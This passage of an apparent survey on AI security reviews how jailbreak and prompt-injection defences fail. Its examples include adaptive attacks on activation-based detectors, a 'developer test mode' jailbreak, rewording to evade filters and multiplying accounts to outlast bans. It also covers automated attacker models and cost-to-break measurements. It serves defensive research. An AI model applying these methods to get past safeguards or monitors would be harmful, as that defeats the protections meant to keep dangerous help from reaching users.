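The choice of defences limits how far the result extends to jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested only RPO and circuit breakers against jailbreaks, and used prompt injection or similar attacks for the other ten defences. At least three of the four detectors are small classifiers of an older design, and none of the twelve defences resembles Anthropic's classifiers trained from written rules. Nasr and colleagues also left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attack would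 certainly fail in most scenarios. Such agents suit only some tasks, but leaving them out makes the overall record look worse for defenders.

The failure of circuit breakers fits the earlier results from Wang and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues take the failure as a sign that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. They expect real protection only when the developer keeps searching for new attacks during training, as in self-play, and even then mainly against the kinds of attack that the search covers.

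### Detectors that read internal activity

A detector that reads the model's internal activity has more information than one that reads only text, so it might be harder to evade. JBShield, a detector of this kind, blocks a prompt only when the activity shows both a harmful subject and a jailbreak. Its designers reported that in some settings no attacks succeeded. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) evaded it with an attack that hides the harmful subject but leaves the signs of a jailbreak in place. The attack succeeded 46% of the time on average against a small Llama model, and recalibrating the detector did not remove the weakness.

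Another detector, HiddenDetect, shares JBShield's weakness to adaptive attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compares four detectors of internal activity, each facing an attack designed for it. HiddenDetect caught almost nothing, and the attack got harmful answers past it in 78% of cases on one model and 90% on another.

Derya and Sunar propose a replacement that checks whether the activity is consistent across several network layers. Their best attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing. This is a good result, but they designed both the defence and the attack, and the thirteen image defences also looked good until outsiders tested them. Derya and Sunar also studied only one family of jailbreaks.

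These attacks need a copy of the model, because the attacker has to calculate how each change to a prompt affects the model's internal activity. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but customers of a hosted service can't, so the results are weaker evidence against the probes that companies run on their own computers. An attacker would have to develop the prompt on another model and hope that it also worked on the hosted one.

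### People and automated attacks

In 2024 the best attackers were people. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers at Scale AI attack a small Llama model protected by each of four defences, including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request and could hold a conversation with the model. After a partial or doubtful success, a second or third person sometimes tried.

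People succeeded on 70% of requests against Cygnet, a commercial defence whose developers had reported that no automated attacks succeeded. Against the other three defences, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. A successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average. Automated tests also misranked the defences, since people broke Cygnet more often than they broke circuit breakers, although Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better.

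The same study included a model from which researchers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge after training. People recovered 26 percentage points more of that knowledge than all the automated attacks combined. This supports the earlier warning that such methods can leave some of the knowledge behind.

However, part of the gap between the human and automated attacks arose because the automated ones were mostly limited to a single prompt, a restriction real attackers would not face. About 92% of the successful human attacks on harmful requests needed more than one turn. The automated attacks also ran with default settings, and Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two.

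Nasr and colleagues made a fairer comparison a year later. They held a prompt-injection competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants broke all 40 challenges. In each of 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

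The competition also shows that success rates per attempt can be misleading. On five of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place than with no defence. PromptGuard can only block text, so it shouldn't make attacks easier. The scoring is a more likely explanation, because it rewarded short prompts and so encouraged people who had found a working attack to submit more versions of it.

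By July 2026 automated attackers had overtaken human red-teamers, at least at prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to write attacks, on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. It found working attacks in far more of the scenarios than human red-teamers had. Even GPT-5.5, which had no special training for attacks, roughly matched the human red-teamers when it had to write a single attack without practice.

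### More capable attackers

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how an attacking model's general ability affects its success. They removed refusals from 22 open models so that they would agree to attack, and ran more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Against any one target, success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

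A safeguard can therefore go out of date without changing. If a company keeps a model in service for two years, attackers will have better models to use against it by the end. But capability is not the only factor. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability scores would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training.

They also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. The forecast represents a person by a fixed test score, so it applies to people working without AI help. Attackers who use the latest models won't lose effectiveness in the same way.

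The strongest attackers in that study still followed methods that researchers had designed. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models only a written instruction and ten turns of conversation with each of nine targets. For 68 of 70 harmful requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. The paper's headline figure of 97% counts a request as successful if any pairing succeeded, so it doesn't show how often a typical attack works.

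As the attacker, DeepSeek-R1 obtained the most harmful kind of answer from at least one target for 90% of the requests, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B for only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plans to the target or lost track of its role as the attacker. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave the most harmful kind of answer to 90% of requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3%. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even the most compliant one gave such answers to only 4%, so the conversation accounted for most of the harmful answers.

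Training can make up for an attacking model's small size. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained to attack over several turns succeeded 82–93% of the time against three models that were not used in its training. Models that had only been stripped of their refusals attacked poorly, which suggests that an attacker needs a model that is good at persuasion as well as one that complies.

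AI systems have also begun to automate work that Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that received more than 30 published attack algorithms, then wrote and tested new ones without human help. The best new algorithm got past an open safety classifier from OpenAI on 80% of test requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with 48% for the best existing one. Another new algorithm broke MetaSecAlign in every case, compared with 82% for earlier automated methods.

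The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. The method also needs full access to the target's weights. It is a strong test of new defences and takes few resources to run, and *Claudini* argues that designers should treat it as the minimum standard.

Breaking an unfamiliar research defence from start to finish has been harder for AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this with published defences for image classifiers. According to *Claudini*, the best agents reached 21% success on the real defences and 75% on versions written as exercises. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

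### One attempt or fifteen

An attacker who keeps trying gets more chances to succeed by luck and can learn from each failure. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark that can separate these two advantages. It has 21 scenarios, mainly about prompt injection and leaks of private data. In each contest, an attacking model gets up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them, while the defending model starts a fresh session each round, as it would if a user kept opening new chats.

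| Defending model | Attacker succeeds in the first round | Attacker succeeds within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

All three models would have appeared almost perfectly secure in a single-round test. The attack success rate was still rising after 15 rounds, so a longer test would have found more failures.

The table alone doesn't prove that the attacker learned anything. If each of 15 independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 14% of the time, which is close to Gemini's figure. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios with the same limit of 15 attempts. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while one that couldn't see them won none. Wallace and colleagues similarly found, with a different attacker, that refining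 an attack step by step worked better than making separate attempts with the same number of queries.

Average rates also hid large differences between tasks, so a developer who looked only at the overall rate would not know which weakness to fix. In a follow-up with more contests, attackers got Opus to reveal a secret from its session in 30 of 60 contests, but never got it to accept a forged review score. Gemini revealed the secret in 3 of 60 but accepted the forgery in 26.

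Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending model to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, attackers' success rate fell from 41% to 26%. It fell to zero in two scenarios that depended on false authority, but did not change in the one about the session secret.

### Defences that respond during the attack

In nearly all of these tests, the defence stayed the same however many times the attacker tried. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per scenario in their search, and no developer closed the attacker's account or fixed a weakness partway through. This design is right for testing whether a defence is sound in itself, and the results show that fixed defences fail against persistent attackers. But a company that monitors its service can also close accounts and fix weaknesses during an attack.

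Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, studied one such response, which is to end a session after several suspicious requests. Their data come from an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. For about five weeks in late 2024, the game randomly assigned players to different models and types of application, varied the order of the defences, and recorded 279,675 prompts.

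The single defences were a check for forbidden words, a language model that judged each exchange, and a detailed instruction to keep the password secret. Players who had beaten all three separately then faced them together, and only 3–6% got through, depending on the type of application. The defences overlapped little. In a later test on the same players' prompts, only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers could still get past combinations of detectors, which is compatible with this result because adding layers stops most people but not all.

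Pfister and colleagues also measured what ordinary users lose. They score a defence D by

V(D) = (1 − λ) × Q(D) + λ × R(D)

Q is security, measured by the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who never succeed during a session. R is usefulness, measured by the session completion rate, the share of harmless sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to express how much usefulness matters compared with security.

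Suppose one defence stops 90% of attackers and leaves 98% of harmless sessions untouched, while a stricter one stops 97% and leaves 90% untouched. With λ at 0.5, the scores are 0.940 and 0.935, so the milder defence is slightly better. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.916 and 0.956, so the stricter one is better. A developer worried about weapons would choose a low λ. The formula weights all successful attacks equally unless the developer adds weights for severity.

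Usefulness depends heavily on which users the developer counts. Most defences in the game did much worse on harmless requests that Pfister and colleagues wrote to look suspicious than on ordinary ones. Detailed security instructions also reduced usefulness, even when the model refused nothing, by making its answers to ordinary questions shorter and changing their content.

Ending a session after three blocked requests stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all of the fixed defences. Such a rule would also end some legitimate sessions, especially those of users whose questions often trigger the filter. If a filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each request, a session of 50 requests has about a 1.4% chance of reaching three flags. For a chemist whose questions trigger the filter 10% of the time, the chance is 89%.

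The 75% figure is also not an adaptive result, because Pfister and colleagues applied the rule afterwards to sessions whose players had never faced it. Players who knew that a third mistake would end the session might have tested their ideas more cautiously or opened another session.

Jain and colleagues' benchmark shows that starting a new session can help an attacker. In one control, which varied only the defending model's memory, the attacker succeeded in 57% of contests when the model had no memory of earlier attempts and in 31% when it did. A user can erase that memory by starting a new chat, unless the service links chats through the user's account.

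Closing accounts would be a stronger defence, but automated search doesn't need very many attempts. In the AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues broke, the typical first success came after 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. If the service flagged half of all attempts and closed an account at the third flag, each account would allow about six attempts. An attacker would need roughly 3 to 19 accounts. The number might be higher on a real service, because it would give the attacker less feedback than some of these tests did.

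An attacker can avoid bans by practising on another model first, but the attacks that work there may fail on the target. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful prompt sequences without letting the attacker adjust them. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they were developed on and in 12% against the other models. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks developed on Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

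A third of the replays failed even against an unchanged model, so an attack that works once may fail when copied. Updating the defence should make copying harder, but none of these experiments let the defender update it and then let the attacker try again.

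## Records of how attacks and detectors age

The tests in the last section lasted minutes or days, and the defence usually stayed the same throughout. On a real service, attacks and defences both change over months. Users share jailbreaks and switch to new ones when the old ones stop working, while developers update their models. Researchers can't control this process, but dated records give some idea of how quickly a detector goes out of date and how long a jailbreak keeps working.

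### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues assembled the most detailed record of a detector's ageing. Companies keep their users' conversations private, so the researchers built their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, from public sources. It has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from an earlier collection of prompts from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and most of the rest come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked.

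JailbreakChat's vote counts show how popular each jailbreak was, but not how often people used it. Piet and colleagues therefore estimated daily use from 188 archived copies of the site, filling in the counts for the days between copies. They left each jailbreak out until the day it received the most votes, which they treated as the day it became widely known. For each day they then drew ten jailbreaks at random, using one of two rules for each draw with equal probability. The rule for novices, who look for something well known, is

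probability of choosing jailbreak i = v_i / Σ_j v_j

where v_i is the jailbreak's votes in favour minus its votes against. The rule for experienced users, who follow the latest methods, replaces v_i with the speed at which v_i is rising. Both rules count negative values as zero.

Suppose an old jailbreak has 900 net votes and gains 2 a day, while a new one has 100 and gains 18 a day. Novices would choose the old one 90% of the time and experienced users 10% of the time, so each jailbreak would make up about half of the day's sample. Piet and colleagues then added a different harmful question to each jailbreak, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the questions.

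A detector based on a small Llama model was trained on the first month of data and set to block 0.1% of harmless requests. It missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When allowed to block 1% of harmless requests, it missed only 2.5% of attacks in the last month. The size of the decline is uncertain. At the stricter setting, the fixed detector missed an average of 4.2% of attacks over the whole period, with a margin of error of two percentage points across ten repeated runs.

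A miss rate of 5.5% could still mean serious exposure. These jailbreaks are universal, so one that the detector misses will probably get past it with most harmful questions. An attacker who finds such a jailbreak would succeed far more than 5.5% of the time.

A detector could also go out of date sooner against real attacks, which may be more varied than those in the simulation. The 3,000 prompts drawn from JailbreakChat use only 74 different jailbreaks, so each appears about 40 times on average, and the simulated novices keep using popular older jailbreaks.

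### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Having people label each week's prompts to retrain the detector is too expensive on a service with millions of users, so Piet and colleagues tried using the detector's own labels. People labelled only the first month of prompts. After that, the current detector labelled each week's new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The researchers treated those labels as correct and trained the next detector on all the prompts collected so far.

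At a false positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining cut the share of missed attacks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on entirely correct labels gave the same result.

Training a new detector on the old one's labels in this way works only if the old detector already recognises most of the new attacks. When someone adds a new opening paragraph to a familiar jailbreak, the old detector still catches it, and the new detector learns the added paragraph too. But if the whole technique is new, the old detector labels it harmless, and the new detector learns to let it through.

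The experiments support this explanation. The table shows the share of attacks missed at a 1% false positive rate when the first detector had different amounts of correctly labelled data.

| Updates | Started with one month of data | Started with one week of data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Weekly, with correct labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.2% | 2.5% |

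With only a week of starting data, a detector retrained on its own labels ended up slightly worse than one that was never retrained. Retraining it every two months instead of weekly raised its miss rate to 3.7%. Retraining only on the half of the prompts the detector was least sure about, to save money, didn't help either. That detector missed 2.2% of attacks even with a full month of starting data, probably because its labels for those prompts were the most likely to be wrong.

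A developer who uses this method therefore needs a warning when attacks stop changing gradually. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a monitor that tracks the whole stream of incoming attacks and signals when their overall character has changed enough to justify recalibrating the detector. Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If a statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a developer runs it independently every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%, so the monitor needs a method that accounts for constant checking. Nobody has yet compared this monitor with Piet and colleagues' retraining.

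### Testing what a suspicious prompt unlocks

Piet and colleagues also built a system, called active monitoring, for attacks that look like nothing in the training data. It ignores a prompt's wording and checks whether the prompt can unlock other harmful requests:

1. A moderation tool checks the chat model's answer. If the answer is harmful, the system examines the prompt that produced it.
2. A language model separates the exploit from the harmful question. It did this correctly in 95% of tests.
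3. The system combines the exploit with ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small chat model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak.

Counting the kinds of harm helps avoid false alarms. A long violent story may make the small model continue the story no matter which question the system inserts. All ten answers are then harmful in the same way, so the system doesn't report a jailbreak.

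At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, because it never examines a prompt whose answer looks harmless. On these familiar jailbreaks, the retrained detector missed only 0.2% of all attempts.

The ranking reversed when Piet and colleagues tried GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were not in the collection. Of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 79% and the retrained detector caught 14%. For AutoDAN, the figures were 51% and 10%. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the language model couldn't separate the exploit from the question when part of the prompt was nonsense.

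Like other monitoring after the fact, this method can't stop the first use of a jailbreak. It is better suited to detecting new attacks, a step missing from most of the experiments on rapid response. An analyst could confirm the attacks it finds and add them to the detector's training data. However, the method targets only universal jailbreaks, so it would usually miss one written for a single question.

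### What newer records add

The attacks in JailbreaksOverTime are all from 2023. Nearly all are universal jailbreaks that people wrote to work in a single message, and the study left out adaptive attacks. Attackers today also use automated tools and long conversations. An attacker who knew about the weekly retraining could try to corrupt it, as Huang and colleagues did with rapid response. The figures of 5.5% and 0.3% are therefore best treated as measurements of one period, not as estimates for a service in 2026.

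More recent collections are larger. JailbreakDB, which *SoK* (2025) introduced, has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and more than a million harmless ones. It records each prompt's source and tactic but has no date column, so researchers can't use it directly to measure ageing.

Sangfor's record of its 2026 updates is more useful, because Ming and colleagues tested every version of the company's classifier on six of the recorded threats, including ones that version had not yet learned. Their results therefore show whether an update for one threat helps against the others. The record is not a neutral measure of ageing, though, because Sangfor counted only threats that had got past its classifier.

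Updating the classifier for other threats helped only a little against a new one. The original classifier had an F1 score of 58 out of 100 on requests disguised as mathematics. After updates for five other threats, two of which were jailbreak techniques, it scored 69. The update for the mathematical disguise raised the score to 97. Each new version was also trained on examples kept from all earlier rounds, and the score for the first threat fell only from 96.7 after its own update to 96.2 five updates later. A classifier maintained in this way can keep detecting old attacks, but it remains weak against a new technique until somebody adds examples of it to the training data.

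Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, dispute the idea of an arms race. They analysed a sample of about 104,000 from 2.2 million real conversations, using complexity measures such as vocabulary, predictability and how well the text compresses. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. In WildChat, the only one of their six collections that covered a long enough period to track change, users' messages grew no more complex over time, while the models' answers became less toxic after June 2023.

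These findings are encouraging about ordinary users, but they don't imply that detectors stay up to date. A new jailbreak can be as simple as the last one and still use words that weren't in a detector's training data. Creo and colleagues also identified jailbreaks by toxicity, counting an attempt when an automated tool rated the user's messages toxic and a success when it rated the answers toxic too. This method might miss a polite request for help with a weapon, and it would count an exchange of insults as a jailbreak. The researchers acknowledge that experts could develop more sophisticated attacks for others to copy.

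### How long a jailbreak keeps working

Detectors go out of date because attackers change methods, but attackers don't have to change if the old method still works. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, studied the period when jailbreaks first became popular. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and sorted them into 131 groups with similar wording. (This is the forum collection from which Piet and colleagues took their 900 prompts.)

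Most groups disappeared quickly. About 91% had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for an average of 42 days. The 11 larger groups circulated for 208 days on average and involved 24 user accounts each, compared with two for the small groups. The researchers suggest that people kept sharing and modifying the prompts that worked.

A developer who watched only public forums would have learned of some attacks very late. One group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord, where many discussions are private, to Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, so that developers wouldn't find them. This could have delayed the start of work on a fix by almost five months.

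Circulation is only indirect evidence that a jailbreak works, so Shen and colleagues also tested prompts from the 11 larger groups on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5:

| Version | Average success rate | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June version gave almost no extra protection, although the oldest of these groups had been public since January. The November version stopped most of the prompts. This suggests an exposure window of five to ten months for the oldest prompts, far longer than the few days developers now hope to take to respond.

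OpenAI did not explain the improvement, but the new safeguard apparently detected the jailbreaks' wording and refused whatever came with it. When the researchers put an ineffective jailbreak around a harmless question, such as a simple sum, the November version still refused. It also answered about 42% of the test questions, many of them about politics, law or money, when they came without a jailbreak, so adding one made an answer less likely.

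Small changes to the wording made some of the prompts effective again. Changing about a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Three prompts from the smaller groups worked more than 80% of the time without any changes. After the update, many prompts were no longer useful as originally worded, but an attacker willing to edit them could keep using the same ideas.

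Later tests found similar declines in other fixed attacks. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated a set of published attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. After an update to GPT-3.5 in February 2024, every attack became less successful except PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewording its request in response to the target's answers. Success rates against GPT-4 were more stable. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published methods on 12 GPT and Llama models and found that newer models generally resisted them better. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer fully met the original harmful request, and by this standard some methods had never worked as well as their inventors reported.

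A newer model isn't always more resistant. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that a family of fixed rewriting tricks hardly worked against Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. But the newest model it tested, Fable 5.1, did worst on the two kinds of attack tried against all three models. Those attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 2.7% against Fable 5. A developer can't assume that a fix in one model will carry over to the next, so it has to repeat the old tests on every release.

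Some developers seem not to have done even this for well-known attacks. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) found that a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading models. They developed it into a stronger universal jailbreak and reported it to several companies. Some didn't reply, and others said jailbreaks were outside their reward programmes. The paper gives no success rates for individual models, so it is better evidence of slow responses than of how weak any particular model was.

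### The DeepSeek-V4-Pro test

The clearest recent case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested its safeguards for FAR.AI with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request they made directly.

They then tried a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on V4-Pro for 100% of the requests. The attack took about 15 minutes of effort and required only the ability to send the model a message. Two other simple attacks each succeeded 99.6% of the time. While jailbroken, the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, unlike the models in Anthropic's tests that lost much of their ability under attack.

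The public jailbreak relies on the pretence that the model is in an unrestricted test mode for developers, an idea even older than DeepSeek-V3.2. Prompts that used this pretence formed one of the largest groups in Shen and colleagues' collection and circulated for 280 days in 2023. One of them was the most popular jailbreak on JailbreakChat that June. The wording has since changed, but the same basic trick could still defeat a new model in 2026.

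FAR.AI ran its attacks through DeepSeek's own hosted service, so published weights don't explain this failure. DeepSeek could have used a classifier there to check requests and answers. It could also have tried the known jailbreak before releasing the model and trained the model to resist it. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the model's own safeguards had failed to deal with a publicly known weakness. This was a failure of ordinary reactive defence, since the attack was already public and testing for it would have taken almost no effort.

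The result applies to the version that FAR.AI tested in May. *New AI Model*, an article on the news site it-daily, describes a later version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which may have different safeguards. But its release did not change the copies of the earlier version that people had already downloaded.

### Why developers can't patch released weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The developer of a hosted model keeps the only copy, so a fix reaches every user at once. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can store them on private machines, modify them and pass them on. The developer cannot delete those copies or make their owners install an update.

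Every stage of reactive defence is much harder when people run their own copies of a model. The developer can't see the conversations, so it can't notice an attack by monitoring, and it has no accounts to close. If it learns of the attack from a public forum, it can build a fix, but the fix reaches only people who choose to download a new version. Somebody who wants harmful help has good reason to keep the vulnerable version, and may not need a jailbreak after training the refusals away.

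In the earlier model of exposure, R, the average time until a fix is in use, is infinite for these downloaded copies. Suppose new working jailbreaks for a model appear at random, on average once every five months. A hosted model whose developer responds in three days would be exposed about 2% of the time. A downloaded copy would stay exposed once the first jailbreak appeared, and the chance that nobody has found one after a year is e^(−12/5), or about 9%. Better safety training can delay that first jailbreak.

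Reactive defence can still protect people who use an open model through a cloud company's service. The company can add classifiers, monitor its customers and switch to a safer version. These measures protect only that service, so a blocked attacker can run the model privately or look for a less careful host.

Published weights also limit how long a fix to a hosted model remains useful. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models. If dangerous abilities follow with a similar delay, fixing a jailbreak in a leading hosted model may block attackers from getting its help for only about eight months, after which they could get similar help from a downloaded model that nobody can update. The estimate covers general ability, so the delay for a specific danger, such as help with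 biological weapons, could be shorter or longer.

Developers who publish weights therefore have to do most of their defensive work before release. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and test the model against every jailbreak known to work on its predecessors. Before publishing the weights, they could also offer the model as a hosted service for a few months and fix the jailbreaks that users find.

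## Measurements of the time and money needed to break deployed models

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. If every system fails, a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Testers therefore began to measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. The argument from cost also depends on this measurement.

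Testers measure effort in expert hours, queries or dollars. Hours depend heavily on the tester's skill, since an experienced red-teamer may find in an afternoon what a novice would never find. Queries are easier to count, and they matter to a developer who can ban accounts, but a program can send thousands of them with little human work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's staff, after a model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe. Dollars allow different kinds of work to be added together, but only if the tester counts all of the work. The best-known dollar figures include only the price of queries.

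### Expert hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. In each test, an expert red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on the other, about 40 times as long. AISI says the jailbreaks it finds produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

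AISI reports one search per system, and search times depend partly on luck, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. As a rough check, if both systems were equally hard to break and success were equally likely in every minute of searching, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time.

The first search also involved finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the second required developing a new jailbreak. Blocking the public jailbreak might have lengthened the first search from minutes to hours, even without improving protection against new attacks, so ordinary reactive work could account for part of the difference. AISI credits both new layers of defence, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. It doesn't name the two systems or say that they came from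 the same developer, so the comparison may not measure any one company's progress.

Biology is also one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, the leader of AISI's red team said that requests outside the protected categories took about 10 minutes. Among the newest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. AISI thinks the main reason for the difference is how much effort each company puts into building and testing its defences, along with which models it chooses to give the strongest ones.

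More capable models aren't necessarily safer. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger relationship, but they used models as attackers, whereas people wrote the competition's attacks. AISI adds that a capable model may even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that its classifier doesn't. Ball and colleagues studied this gap in theory.

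### AISI's results from 2026

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A measurement of the hours needed to break a model can therefore go out of date as attackers' tools improve.

AISI's later results mostly concern cyberattacks. The same month, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) reported that AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for the model, which was then the company's most capable for software work. The jailbreak needed only one user message and had a pass rate of 0.778 on a set of forbidden cyber requests.

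The technology news site The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the version AISI attacked, and the final version may have been harder to break.

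Testers also jailbroke OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, and didn't seem to make the model less skilled. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated each attack AISI reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

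OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Outside experts apparently still found weaknesses that this search had missed.

The domains, models and test conditions differ, so these results don't form a trend. But the six hours needed for a cyber jailbreak is close to the seven hours needed for a biology jailbreak in the earlier report, when AISI found most other subjects much easier to jailbreak. This suggests that at least one developer has extended strong protection beyond biology, though the published times are still only about a day's work for an expert.

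AISI and CAISI, its US counterpart, also tested Kimi K3, the open-weight model that preceded K3.1 Pro. NIST reports that K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. The Decoder adds that it did so without pushback, so an attacker needed no jailbreak for those requests.

### A price in dollars

AISI's measurements in hours are hard to compare across models because its experts choose different attacks for each one. FAR.AI instead ran the same attacks on every model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe a toolkit of 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote the techniques because developers often block the exact wording of well-known prompts. The toolkit can combine the techniques into more than 100 million jailbreaks.

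Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The researchers tested the jailbreaks separately in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they used progressively larger tests:

1. They tried each jailbreak on eight harmful requests from a domain and kept it if it worked on at least half.
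2. They tried the surviving jailbreaks on 24 different requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
3. They tried the remaining ones on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75%.

An answer counted as a success only if automated graders found that it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough harmful detail. The table shows how many jailbreaks were universal in at least one domain when FAR.AI tested these models in summer 2026.

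| Model | Developer | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert-designed jailbreaks | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | None found |

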